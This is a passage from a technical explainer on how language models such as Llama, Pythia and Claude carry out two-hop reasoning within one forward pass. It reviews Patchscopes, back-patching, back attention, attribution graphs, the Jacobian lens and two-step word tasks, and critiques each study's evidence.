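Higher consistency means that the model's predictions for the two prompts are more similar. The researchers nudged the vector at the end of the description in the direction that raises recall of Stevie Wonder fastest, and calculated whether consistency rose too. The test works even if the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is, because it only has to give the same wrong answer to both prompts.

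By chance, each score would rise in 50% of cases. At the best layer for each model, the results were:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, against a changed song or other subject | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, against a changed relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at the first hop, identifying the singer, but no better at the second, using the singer to find the spouse. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier work found that the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models.

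The paper's best-known figure, that models use the two-hop pathway in more than 80% of prompts for some types of query, overstates the result. The researchers set the threshold for the two hops together at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and 12 of the 52 types passed it in the 70B model when the comparison changed the subject. Across all types, both tests succeeded for 46% of queries in the 7B model, compared with 25% expected by chance.

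These tests also provide little evidence about the order of the steps. In the 7B model, recall of the bridge entity (the singer) was clearest in the last layer. Recall there can't help answer the query, because no later layer can move the information from the song title to the end of the prompt. The logit lens works best on late layers, so a late peak doesn't mean that the model identifies the singer late.

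### From 82,020 queries to a few hundred

Biran and colleagues instead used Patchscopes, which can read early layers. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

The two shortcut filters discard a query if the model still answers it with either the song or "the performer of" deleted. They removed about 8,000 to 11,700 queries per model.

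The experiments use small samples of the remaining queries. For each model, the researchers took 172 to 656 queries that it answered correctly, after checking that it could also give the first fact on its own. They took another 202 to 595 that it got wrong despite correctly answering the separate questions about each fact. They capped the number of queries for each type of bridge entity so that people or countries could not dominate. The percentages that follow therefore describe a balanced sample and might differ for a random one.

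### John Lennon at "Imagine", Yoko Ono at "is"

The researchers examined two positions, the last token of "Imagine" and the final "is". The model has already read both relations, "spouse of" and "performer of", when it reaches "Imagine". The table shows how often Patchscopes recovered each entity in correctly answered queries, the mean layer at which it first did so, and that layer as a fraction of the model's depth.

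| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 (0.28) | 41%, layer 15.3 (0.48) | 73%, layer 16.2 (0.51) |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 (0.19) | 34%, layer 18.2 (0.46) | 71%, layer 16.9 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 (0.28) | 37%, layer 14.3 (0.45) | 74%, layer 13.5 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 (0.34) | 46%, layer 35.2 (0.44) | 86%, layer 30.7 (0.38) |
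| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 (0.17) | 75%, layer 11.4 (0.36) | 80%, layer 14.1 (0.44) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 (0.14) | 66%, layer 12.2 (0.34) | 77%, layer 13.5 (0.38) |

In all six models, John Lennon appears at "Imagine" in an earlier layer than Yoko Ono appears at "is". This order is the study's main evidence for sequential composition. The gap is 7 to 9 layers in four of the models, but under 5 in Llama 3 8B and under 4 in Llama 3 70B, even though the 70B model has 80 layers.

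The answer also first appears, on average, near or before the middle of the network, which is earlier than describing the second hop as happening in the "later layers" suggests. It becomes the model's leading candidate for the next word much later. When the researchers applied the output vocabulary matrix to what each MLP adds at "is", the MLPs that first ranked the predicted word highest were on average 62% to 87% of the way through the network. The late layers may mostly be turning an answer the model already has into a prediction.

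To check that information moves from "Imagine" to "is", Biran and colleagues used attention knockout, blocking attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time. If the model then lost the correct answer, those layers had carried information it needed. The researchers also ran two decoding tests and counted a transfer if any of the three tests was positive. They detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, at a mean depth of 31% to 40%.

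However, knockout doesn't show what information was transferred. A model that goes directly from "spouse of the performer of Imagine" to Yoko Ono would also have to use the song title, so blocking attention to the title would disrupt that computation too.

### The bridge often reaches the last token after the answer

The two columns for "is" fit the account less well. In Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models, the bridge first becomes decodable at "is" in a later layer than the answer does, 4.5 layers later in the 70B model. The bridge comes first by less than one layer in Llama 2 7B and somewhat more clearly, by 2.7 and 1.3 layers, in the two Pythia models.

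In three of the models, the answer is on average readable at the last token, "is", before the bridge, John Lennon. These models therefore probably don't usually work by having attention heads copy "John Lennon" to "is" and an MLP there look up his spouse, since the bridge should then be readable first. The spouse lookup may already begin at "Imagine", because the model has processed "spouse of" by then, and the heads may copy something closer to "Yoko Ono" to "is". The heads could also copy John Lennon in a form that Patchscopes fails to put into words.

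The comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of queries. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge at "is" in 37% of queries and the answer in 74%. A fairer comparison of the two layers would use only queries where both the bridge and the answer were found.

Biran and colleagues don't report looking for the answer at "Imagine" itself, so their evidence doesn't show whether the bridge appears there first. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for both at the corresponding token in two-hop questions to Llama 3 8B. On average, the bridge first appeared there at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 5.2. Readings from such early layers are noisy, but in these the bridge came only slightly before the answer. They also found that the order can reverse in questions with more hops.

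### Do failed queries run late?

The title *Hopping Too Late* refers to an explanation of why models fail on these questions. A model may identify John Lennon so late that the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his spouse, as in the broken toy model.

This predicts that the bridge appears later in failed queries than in successful ones. The researchers say it generally does, but the difference varies by model. At "Imagine", the bridge appears 3.0 layers later in Llama 3 8B, 2.1 later in Llama 3 70B and 1.3 later in Pythia 12B. In Llama 2 7B the delay is only 0.2 layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appears slightly earlier in failed queries. The paper's main illustration uses Llama 3 8B, which has the largest delay.

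In five of the six models, the transfer to the last token also happened earlier in failed queries. In Llama 3 70B, it happened at layer 20 on average in failed queries, compared with layer 29 in successful ones. This suggests a second timing problem, in which the last token reads from "Imagine" before the representation there encodes John Lennon. But for failed queries, the knockout test counted any change in the generated text, and a wrong answer may be easier to change than a right one.

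*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes a similar problem in questions about ambiguous words. After "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank.", a model has to represent "bank" as a river bank before the tokens of the following question attend to it. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, blocking attention to the fishing clue reduced accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers. Anything the model computed about the bank after that came too late to affect the answer.

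### Back-patching: giving a vector a second run

To test whether failed queries run out of layers, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. It sends a vector from a later layer through earlier layers again:

1. Run a failed query and save the residual stream at one token, either "Imagine" or "is", after a later layer such as layer 20.
2. Run the same query again from the start.
3. At an earlier layer, such as layer 5, replace the vector at the same token with the saved one.
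4. Let layers 6 and up process it as usual, and record the answer.
5. Repeat for other pairs of layers.

The saved vector comes from the same prompt, rather than a different one as in ordinary activation patching, so the patch adds no outside knowledge. It only gives the vector more layers to pass through, including early layers that store facts the model normally uses for first hops.

The researchers counted a failed query as recovered if at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. The last column of the table comes from their Patchscopes tests on the same failed queries, without back-patching.

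| Model | Recovered by patching "Imagine" | Recovered by patching "is" | Answer already decodable at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 52% |

The highest figure, 66%, is a best case, though it is often quoted as if back-patching fixed two-thirds of failures. The researchers picked the best pair of layers separately for each query, which required knowing the correct answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 possible pairs, and an 80-layer model has more than 3,000. With so many attempts, some patches might produce the right answer just by disrupting the wrong one. Applying the same number of patches with vectors from unrelated queries would show how often that happens.

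The paper also reports that accuracy stayed at 100% on queries the model had already answered correctly. This means only that, for each query, at least one patch left the answer correct, not that back-patching is harmless. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to run a model, and that having the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) later applied back-patching to models that process images as well as text, using one fixed choice of layers for each model and task. Repeating the patch lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, so extra passes through the same layers can't be relied on to replace additional layers. Accuracy probably fell because the vectors drifted too far from those the layers had processed in training.

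### What the recovered queries say about lateness

The pairs of layers that worked are more informative than the recovery rates. In Llama 2 13B, successful patches at "Imagine" mostly took their vector from the lower layers, where the model resolves the first hop. These patches let the first hop finish earlier, so that position could represent John Lennon before the last token read from it. Successful patches at "is" mostly moved the vector from upper layers to lower ones. This fits the missing-facts explanation better, because the second hop can then use facts stored in those lower layers.

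In most models, the two kinds of patch recovered about the same number of queries, so both problems may be common. Patches at "is" recovered more queries in Llama 3 8B, while patches at "Imagine" recovered more in Pythia 6.9B.

Model-editing experiments also support the missing-facts explanation. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that a new fact written into a single layer worked best as a first hop when the layer was early and as a second hop when it was late.

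The last column of the table shows that in a third to two-thirds of failed queries, Patchscopes could already decode Yoko Ono at "is", although the model went on to output something else. In those queries the model had apparently completed the second hop but then ranked another answer higher. Back-patching a late vector that already contains the answer might simply give the model more layers in which to raise that answer's rank. The rates of recovery and of decodable answers are similar, but the paper does not report whether they involve the same queries. If they mostly do, a missing second fact does not explain many of these failures.

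### Mozart's mother's spouse: the bridge wins over the answer

*Back Attention* (2025) examines this kind of competition in detail. It uses queries from the same dataset but puts the relations after the name, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", with the answer Leopold. This order is harder for a model because it processes "Mozart" before it reaches either relation, and "mother" before it reaches "spouse". In the earlier query, both relations came before "Imagine".

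The study traces the computation with a method called logit flow, which works on neurons, the small units inside attention heads and MLPs that each add one vector to the residual stream. A neuron's importance is the amount by which its vector v raises the log probability of the answer s when added to the layer's input h:

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

This method finds neurons in deep layers that directly promote the answer, but neurons in shallow layers often contribute only by activating deeper ones. To find these shallow neurons, the researchers took the 300 most important attention neurons and measured how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. Summing the scores by layer and token position shows where the answer comes from.

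On 889 single-fact queries such as "Mozart's mother is", Llama 2 7B went through four stages:

- At "Mozart", MLP neurons add facts about Mozart to the vector.
- Still at "Mozart", attention neurons extract features from those facts. These include both parents, Maria and Leopold, because the model has not yet read which one the query asks for.
- At "mother" and at the last token, MLP neurons process these features together with the relation.
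- At the same two positions, attention and MLP neurons pick out Maria.

The first two stages take place mostly in layers 7 to 20 and the last two in layers 20 to 31, so recalling one fact uses most of the network's layers. To recall a second fact, the model would need to look up Maria's features in layers 7 to 20, but it identifies Maria only in the deeper layers.

The researchers then compared how the model ranked the correct answer and two likely mistakes on 568 two-hop queries in which all three entities are people. The model ranked the correct answer highest of the three in 52.3% of cases and the bridge (Maria, in the Mozart example) highest in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it ranked highest the answer that skips the first relation, which in the example is Mozart's own spouse, Constanze.

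When the model wrongly answered with the bridge, the deep layers at "mother" had much more influence than in correct cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, activation patching put the importance of that position at 18% in these failures and 5% in correct cases, and two other Llama models showed the same trend. Relying more on the first relation makes the answer worse because the model has no access to later words when it processes "mother". Its vector there is the same as in the simple query "Mozart's mother is", where the right answer is Maria, so a last token that reads from the deep layers at that position is pushed strongly toward "Maria".

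Reading that vector raises Leopold's probability, but it raises Maria's more. *Back Attention* presents this as partial agreement with Biran and colleagues. In both accounts the bridge arrives late, but in the newer one the late layers do contain the second fact, though too weakly to outweigh the bridge. Word order may explain some of the disagreement, because ending the query's first hop on "mother" rather than "Imagine" encourages the model to answer that shorter question.

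### Letting lower layers read from higher ones

The remedy proposed in *Back Attention* is a change to the architecture. In ordinary attention, every token reads from other positions at its own layer. Back attention adds a component that lets a lower layer read from higher ones:

B = softmax(h_low W_Q · (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d) · h_high W_V · W_O

Here h_low holds the vectors at the lower layer and h_high those from the layers above it. The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are trained, and d is the size of the vectors that the component compares. The model first runs normally to produce h_high. It then computes B, adds it to the input of the lower layer, and runs the layers from there again. This takes about 1.8 times the normal computation per token.

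Back attention resembles back-patching but differs in two ways. Training determines what it sends back, so nobody has to search for a pair of layers using the known correct answer. It can also move information between tokens. For the Mozart query, the trained component carried information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, where the model could use the facts about Maria in its lower layers.

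The researchers added the component at layer 6 of five existing models and trained only the new weights. On the two-hop dataset, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. All five models gained between 30 and 37 percentage points and also improved on four other reasoning and arithmetic datasets.

The original models used for comparison had no training on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from learning the format of the questions and the kinds of answer required. A fairer baseline would be a component of the same size, trained on the same data, that can read only from its own layer.

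An experiment with small transformers trained from scratch on addition is better controlled. The models had to learn to add two or three numbers, and adding three can be split into two steps. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, and a two-layer one reached 92.5%. With back attention, which sends the result back through the layer, a one-layer model reached 93.8% using 57% as many parameters as the two-layer model. All the models were trained, so the gain can't come from practice with the format alone.

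## The capital of the state containing Dallas: experiments on Claude

The Llama and Pythia experiments mostly read or moved whole vectors, each of which holds many concepts. Anthropic has published two studies of its Claude models that separate these concepts, so researchers can change "Texas" without changing "Dallas" or "capital". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) used a different tool on later Claude models and measured results over many questions.

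### Replacing neurons with features

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a "replacement model", in which units called features replace the MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to texts about law and government in the state.

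The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. It doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and keep them fixed. The method can therefore show what an attention head carries from "Dallas" to the final "is", but not why the head attends to "Dallas".

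An attribution graph is a map of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. The researchers build it as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on later features and on the output.
3. Delete the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
4. Group the remaining features by meaning, by hand, into "supernodes" such as "Texas".

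The last step, summarizing the graph by hand, leaves out many features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a public graph of the same question for one of Google's Gemma models. In that graph, 1,182 features exceed the study's threshold for influence, and the hand-made summary uses 22 of them.

### Two paths that meet at Austin

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph had two main paths:

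- Dallas → Texas → "say Austin"
- capital → "say a capital" → "say Austin"

The features in the "say a capital" group promote capital names in general, while those in the "say Austin" group promote "Austin" specifically. The Texas and "say a capital" features also raise the score of "Austin" directly. This is similar to Gemma 2, where one group of heads carried the country and another carried the type of answer.

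A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", Claude continued with something other than a capital.

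The changes in Claude's output are better evidence than the changes in its features. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the outputs as the most important check.

### From Texas to California

To test the second step, the researchers made another graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same shape, with features for California and "say Sacramento". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

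This test is much more specific than replacing the whole vector at the city token with one from the Oakland prompt, which would carry over Oakland as well as California. Swapping in other places also worked, though some places that were not U.S. states needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into a computation that normally operates on states.

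### The direct edge from Dallas to Austin

The graph also contains direct positive connections from Dallas features to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. They found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

The Sacramento result shows that the answer depends on the state features, because a model that used only the direct edge would still have answered "Austin". But it doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because suppression does more than remove a feature. Suppose the Texas path normally adds 1 unit to Austin's score and the direct edge adds 4. Setting the Texas features to zero would leave Austin with 4 units, and it might still be the top answer. Forcing them to −5 times their normal value would leave −5 + 4 = −1, and the model would give a different answer, even though the direct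 edge normally supplies most of Austin's score. Setting the Texas features to zero and measuring how much of Austin's lead remains would give a better estimate of each route's contribution.

The direct edge isn't necessarily a memorized answer either, because a feature labeled "Dallas" could also encode something about Texas. That feature would then contain part of the first hop, and its label wouldn't show it.

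Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples, including the Dallas question, come from those successes. The experiment is good evidence that a production model can go from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one forward pass, but it doesn't show how often Claude answers two-hop queries this way.

### How the Jacobian lens works

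Gurnee and colleagues needed a cheaper tool to study many questions. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, requires no trained features. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how a small change to one vector changes another. The researchers compute the lens once per model:

1. For the vector h(ℓ) at one token after layer ℓ, calculate how small changes to it would affect the final residual stream at that token and at every later one.
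2. Average the results over token positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J(ℓ) for each layer.
3. To read a vector, multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's normal output step: softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))).

If J(ℓ) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The matrix corrects for changes of format between layers.

The averaging is important for finding intermediate concepts. On the Dallas prompt alone, a small push toward "Texas" would raise the score of "Austin", because later layers convert "Texas" into "Austin". On a thousand unrelated texts, few of which ask for a capital, the same push mostly makes the model more likely to say "Texas" at some point. The average keeps this general effect, so the lens can show "Texas" rather than "Austin".

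The lens also supplies a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary, which the researchers use to swap concepts. If V holds the directions for "Texas" and "California", and c holds the amounts of each in the vector h, then the new vector is

h′ = h + V · (σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. A vector with 3 units of Texas and none of California becomes one with none of Texas and 3 of California. Everything in the vector that is unrelated to these two directions stays the same.

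### The J-space and its band of layers

Typically, only about 25 lens directions are strongly active at any one point. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions with positive weights. Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space, and the J-space part of a vector never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness, but these experiments do not settle whether Claude has subjective experience.

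In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings from the first 38% of the network's depth are mostly noise, and readings from the last 8% switch to the word the model is about to produce. Intermediate concepts such as spider and France should therefore show up in the layers between.

The lower boundary might reflect the limits of the lens, so the researchers also looked for it without the lens. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something seems to change at this depth, at least for a word the model has just read.

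The model may still resolve intermediate concepts before 38% of its depth. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to decode the bridge entity at 14% to 34% of the depth in open models. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether Claude's early layers contain concepts in a format that the J-lens can't read.

Two theoretical papers also suggest that the lens favors some concepts over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lens preferentially picks up directions whose effects grow strongly and consistently through the network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modified lens that recovers correct intermediate concepts considerably better, which implies that the standard lens misses some.

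### Swapping a spider for an ant

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped spider for ant, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed a planned rhyme and an intermediate concept in a Chinese question about antonyms, which the lens displayed in English.

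In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop questions and replaced each intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a trial as a success only if the model's top answer changed to the one that fit the new concept. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The failures may have occurred because the model used another route, such as a direct edge, or because the lens direction for a single word poorly matched the model's representation of the concept. In a related experiment, swaps failed mostly when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens readout before the swap, which fits either explanation.

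The direction for "spider" might contain a small component of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without any second lookup. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediates or the answers at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. In the successful trials, swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the intermediate comes first, because an answer swap can work only once the model has begun to represent the answer. Before then, the amounts of both answers are close to zero, so exchanging them does nothing.

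All these swaps used directions from the lens. To test whether the J-space part of a concept's vector matters more than the rest, the researchers computed a vector for each intermediate concept in a second way. They averaged Sonnet 4.5's activity over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, such as several descriptions of China, and subtracted the average for all concepts. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop questions.

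| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the new intermediate |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the averaged concept's variance, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. A probe that detects "China" could therefore be responding mostly to information that later layers don't use for the answer.

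Gurnee and colleagues also give an example with two intermediate steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. The stages overlapped, with all three numbers rising together from about a third of the way through the network. 21 reached first place at about 71% of the way through, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In separate patching experiments, each number affected the answer at the depths where the lens showed it.

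### One France for several questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different later computations in Claude can all use the same representation of France. They gave it prompts about the country's capital ("The capital of France is"), language and continent. Each time, they made the same swap from the representation of France to that of China, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also includes a question about currency, for which the answer changed to the yuan.

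These results also help rule out the possibility that the swap inserts a finished answer. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) points out that an ordinary swap often can't distinguish a component that passes on an answer from one that uses an intermediate to compute it, because the output would be the same in either case. In the France experiment, the inserted concept is always China but the output depends on the question, so later layers must combine the country with what the prompt asks for.

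The swap worked less reliably across the full experiment than in this example. The experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 trials. The fitting answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't match the lens directions for the number words.

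France also appears in these questions, so each involves only one lookup. The experiment tests whether different computations can use the same concept, but not whether the model can infer that concept first. The spider experiment tests that inference.

The experiment supports the view that Claude represents the country in a shared format across different kinds of question, but it doesn't rule out separate copies. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This goes a little too far, because the swap applies at every token and across a band of layers and would change several copies at once if they used the same format.

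Such a format would let a later lookup read what an earlier one wrote, which the toy model of the Dallas question did not guarantee. Measurements of Claude's weights suggest that J-space directions suit this role. In the middle layers, the next MLP responds to them about ten times as strongly as to random directions. It responds to the outputs of individual neurons only about as strongly as to random directions.

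### What Claude can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also blocked the J-space instead of changing one concept in it. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, with the widest band in the strongest version. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer it was about to give.

Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions right, but under the strongest blocking its accuracy fell almost to zero. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, spotting the odd one out, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding an answer in a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers and sonnets, it fell well below the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

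Blocking the J-space also sharply reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers from memory, many of which need only one fact. The drop on two-hop questions may therefore come partly from damage to the individual lookups, as well as to the link between them. Asking each half of the two-hop questions separately under the same blocking would show how much of the drop comes from the link.

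On math word problems, blocking did much less harm when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. This is probably because the model can read its written intermediate results back as text, so it doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

A concept can be readable in the J-space without the model's output depending on it. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, though only the answer about the author depended on that representation. The results were similar across eight passages.

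### Results from open models

Other researchers have tried the J-lens on open models. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied it to the spider question in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spider" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it in layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The intermediate concept appeared before the answer, as expected, but the article only read the model's activity and did not change it.

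*MicroLens* (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. At the "Dallas" token in layer 21, the lens ranked Texas second, and swapping it for California there changed the answer to "Sacramento". At the final token in layer 25, the lens ranked Texas first, but the same swap made the model name a state instead of a capital.

By layer 25, the model has probably finished using the state to find the capital, or has too few layers left to do so. A strong push toward "California" then mostly makes it output "California". Llama failed similarly in the Mozart example, where it tended to answer with the mother. But the two swaps differ in both token position and layer, so comparing them can't show which matters. Testing each token position at each layer would separate the two effects.

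*MicroLens* also shows how much the choice of tool affects the apparent timing. On 25 questions about U.S. states, the state first appeared among the J-lens's top five words at the city token at a median layer of 7, compared with 22 for the logit lens. For questions about places elsewhere in the world, the medians were 15 and 24. The 15-layer difference for U.S. states, in a 34-layer model, is larger than most of the gaps between bridge and answer in the Llama and Pythia experiments. A layer number for the bridge therefore means little unless the tool is named, and comparisons of the bridge with the answer should use the same tool for both.

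*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of invited responses that includes one from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda finds the evidence from Claude persuasive and calls the swaps of unspoken intermediates especially compelling. Nanda and two collaborators also reproduced the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but two-hop questions gave a different result on Qwen than on Claude. Swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. They failed to reproduce the rhyme and arithmetic results, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

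Nanda attributes the two-hop result to the questions Qwen could answer being too easy. Many involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. This is the concern behind the champagne example. It applies less to the spider question, because the number 8 has no obvious overlap with spiders, but may apply more to the Dallas question, because Texas and Austin are closely associated.

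## Antonyms, capital letters and translation: two-step word tasks

In the Dallas question, the model looks up a fact in both steps. In other tasks, it finds a word and then only has to change its form or language. Suppose a prompt gives five examples such as "good → Bad" and ends with "fast". The right answer, "Slow", requires finding the antonym, "slow", and capitalizing it. The prompt states neither rule and doesn't contain the word "slow".

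Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Internal Chain-of-Thought* that models do one step of these two-step tasks in earlier layers and the other in later layers. The title is an analogy to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning.

### Fifteen tasks with two steps each

The researchers built 15 tasks of three broad kinds:

- Five tasks find a word and change its case. Besides antonyms, they use synonyms, capital cities, the countries of landmarks and the makers of products.
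- Four tasks find a word and translate it into French or Spanish. For example, "Cenepa River" becomes "Pérou", because the river is in Peru.
- Six tasks select an item from a list of three and then do something with it. For example, "spicy, cowardly, hoop" becomes "h", the first letter of the last word.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with five examples in each prompt.

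A model must learn the task from the examples and carry it out on "fast". These two steps can happen in different layers and even in a different order. Two of the study's three tests concern learning the task, and only one concerns carrying it out.

### Hiding the examples partway through the network

Layer-from context masking cuts the model off from the examples at a chosen depth:

1. Run the prompt normally up to some layer.
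2. From that layer on, block all attention to the examples by adding −∞ to their attention scores, which reduces their weights to zero.
3. Record whether the model gives the final answer or an intermediate one.
4. Repeat, starting the mask at a later layer each time.

The model can't learn the task if the mask starts at the first layer, but if the mask starts late enough, the model has already learned everything it needs. If it learned the whole task at once, its answers should change directly from unrelated words to "Slow" as the mask starts later.

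When the mask started in a middle range of layers, the model often gave an intermediate answer such as "slow". As the mask started later, the share of intermediate answers fell and the share of final answers rose, so the two curves crossed in an X.

This suggests that the models learn "give the antonym" from the examples before they learn "capitalize it", but it doesn't show that they find the antonym before they capitalize it. The result may also partly reflect the fact that most English words are normally written in lower case, so a model with a weak grasp of the task would tend to answer "slow" anyway. The tasks that require lower case have a similar problem, since the capital of France is usually written "Paris" rather than "paris".

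Another weakness is the definition of an intermediate answer. Yang and colleagues accept the result of either step alone, so for "fast" both "slow" and "Fast" qualify. Only "slow" fits the proposed order, in which the model finds the antonym and then capitalizes it. "Fast" would mean that the model had learned to capitalize first.

In one list task, the model sees three countries and has to name the capital of the last one. The intermediate answers are the last country and the capital of the first country. A model that names the first country's capital has learned to give capitals but not which country to choose. An X-shaped plot that combines both kinds of intermediate answer shows that the model learned one part of the task before the other, but not which part came first. In the task of turning "fast" into "Slow", separate curves for "slow" and "Fast" would show the order.

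### Moving a two-step task into a one-step prompt

Cross-task patching tests whether a model represents each step in a form that works without the other:

1. Run 100 prompts for a two-step task, such as antonym then capital letter, and average the residual stream at the last token in each layer.
2. Run a prompt that has no examples, such as one containing only "fast", and replace its last-token vector with the average at one layer.
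3. Measure how often the model now performs one of the steps, giving "slow" in the antonym test or "Fast" in the capitalization test.
4. Try every layer and keep the best result.

The researchers convert the result to a "subtask vector strength":

strength = (accuracy with patch − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with five examples − accuracy with no examples)

If a model scores 10% with no examples, 90% with five examples and 50% with the patch, the strength is 0.5. A strength of 1 means the patch works as well as five examples of that step.

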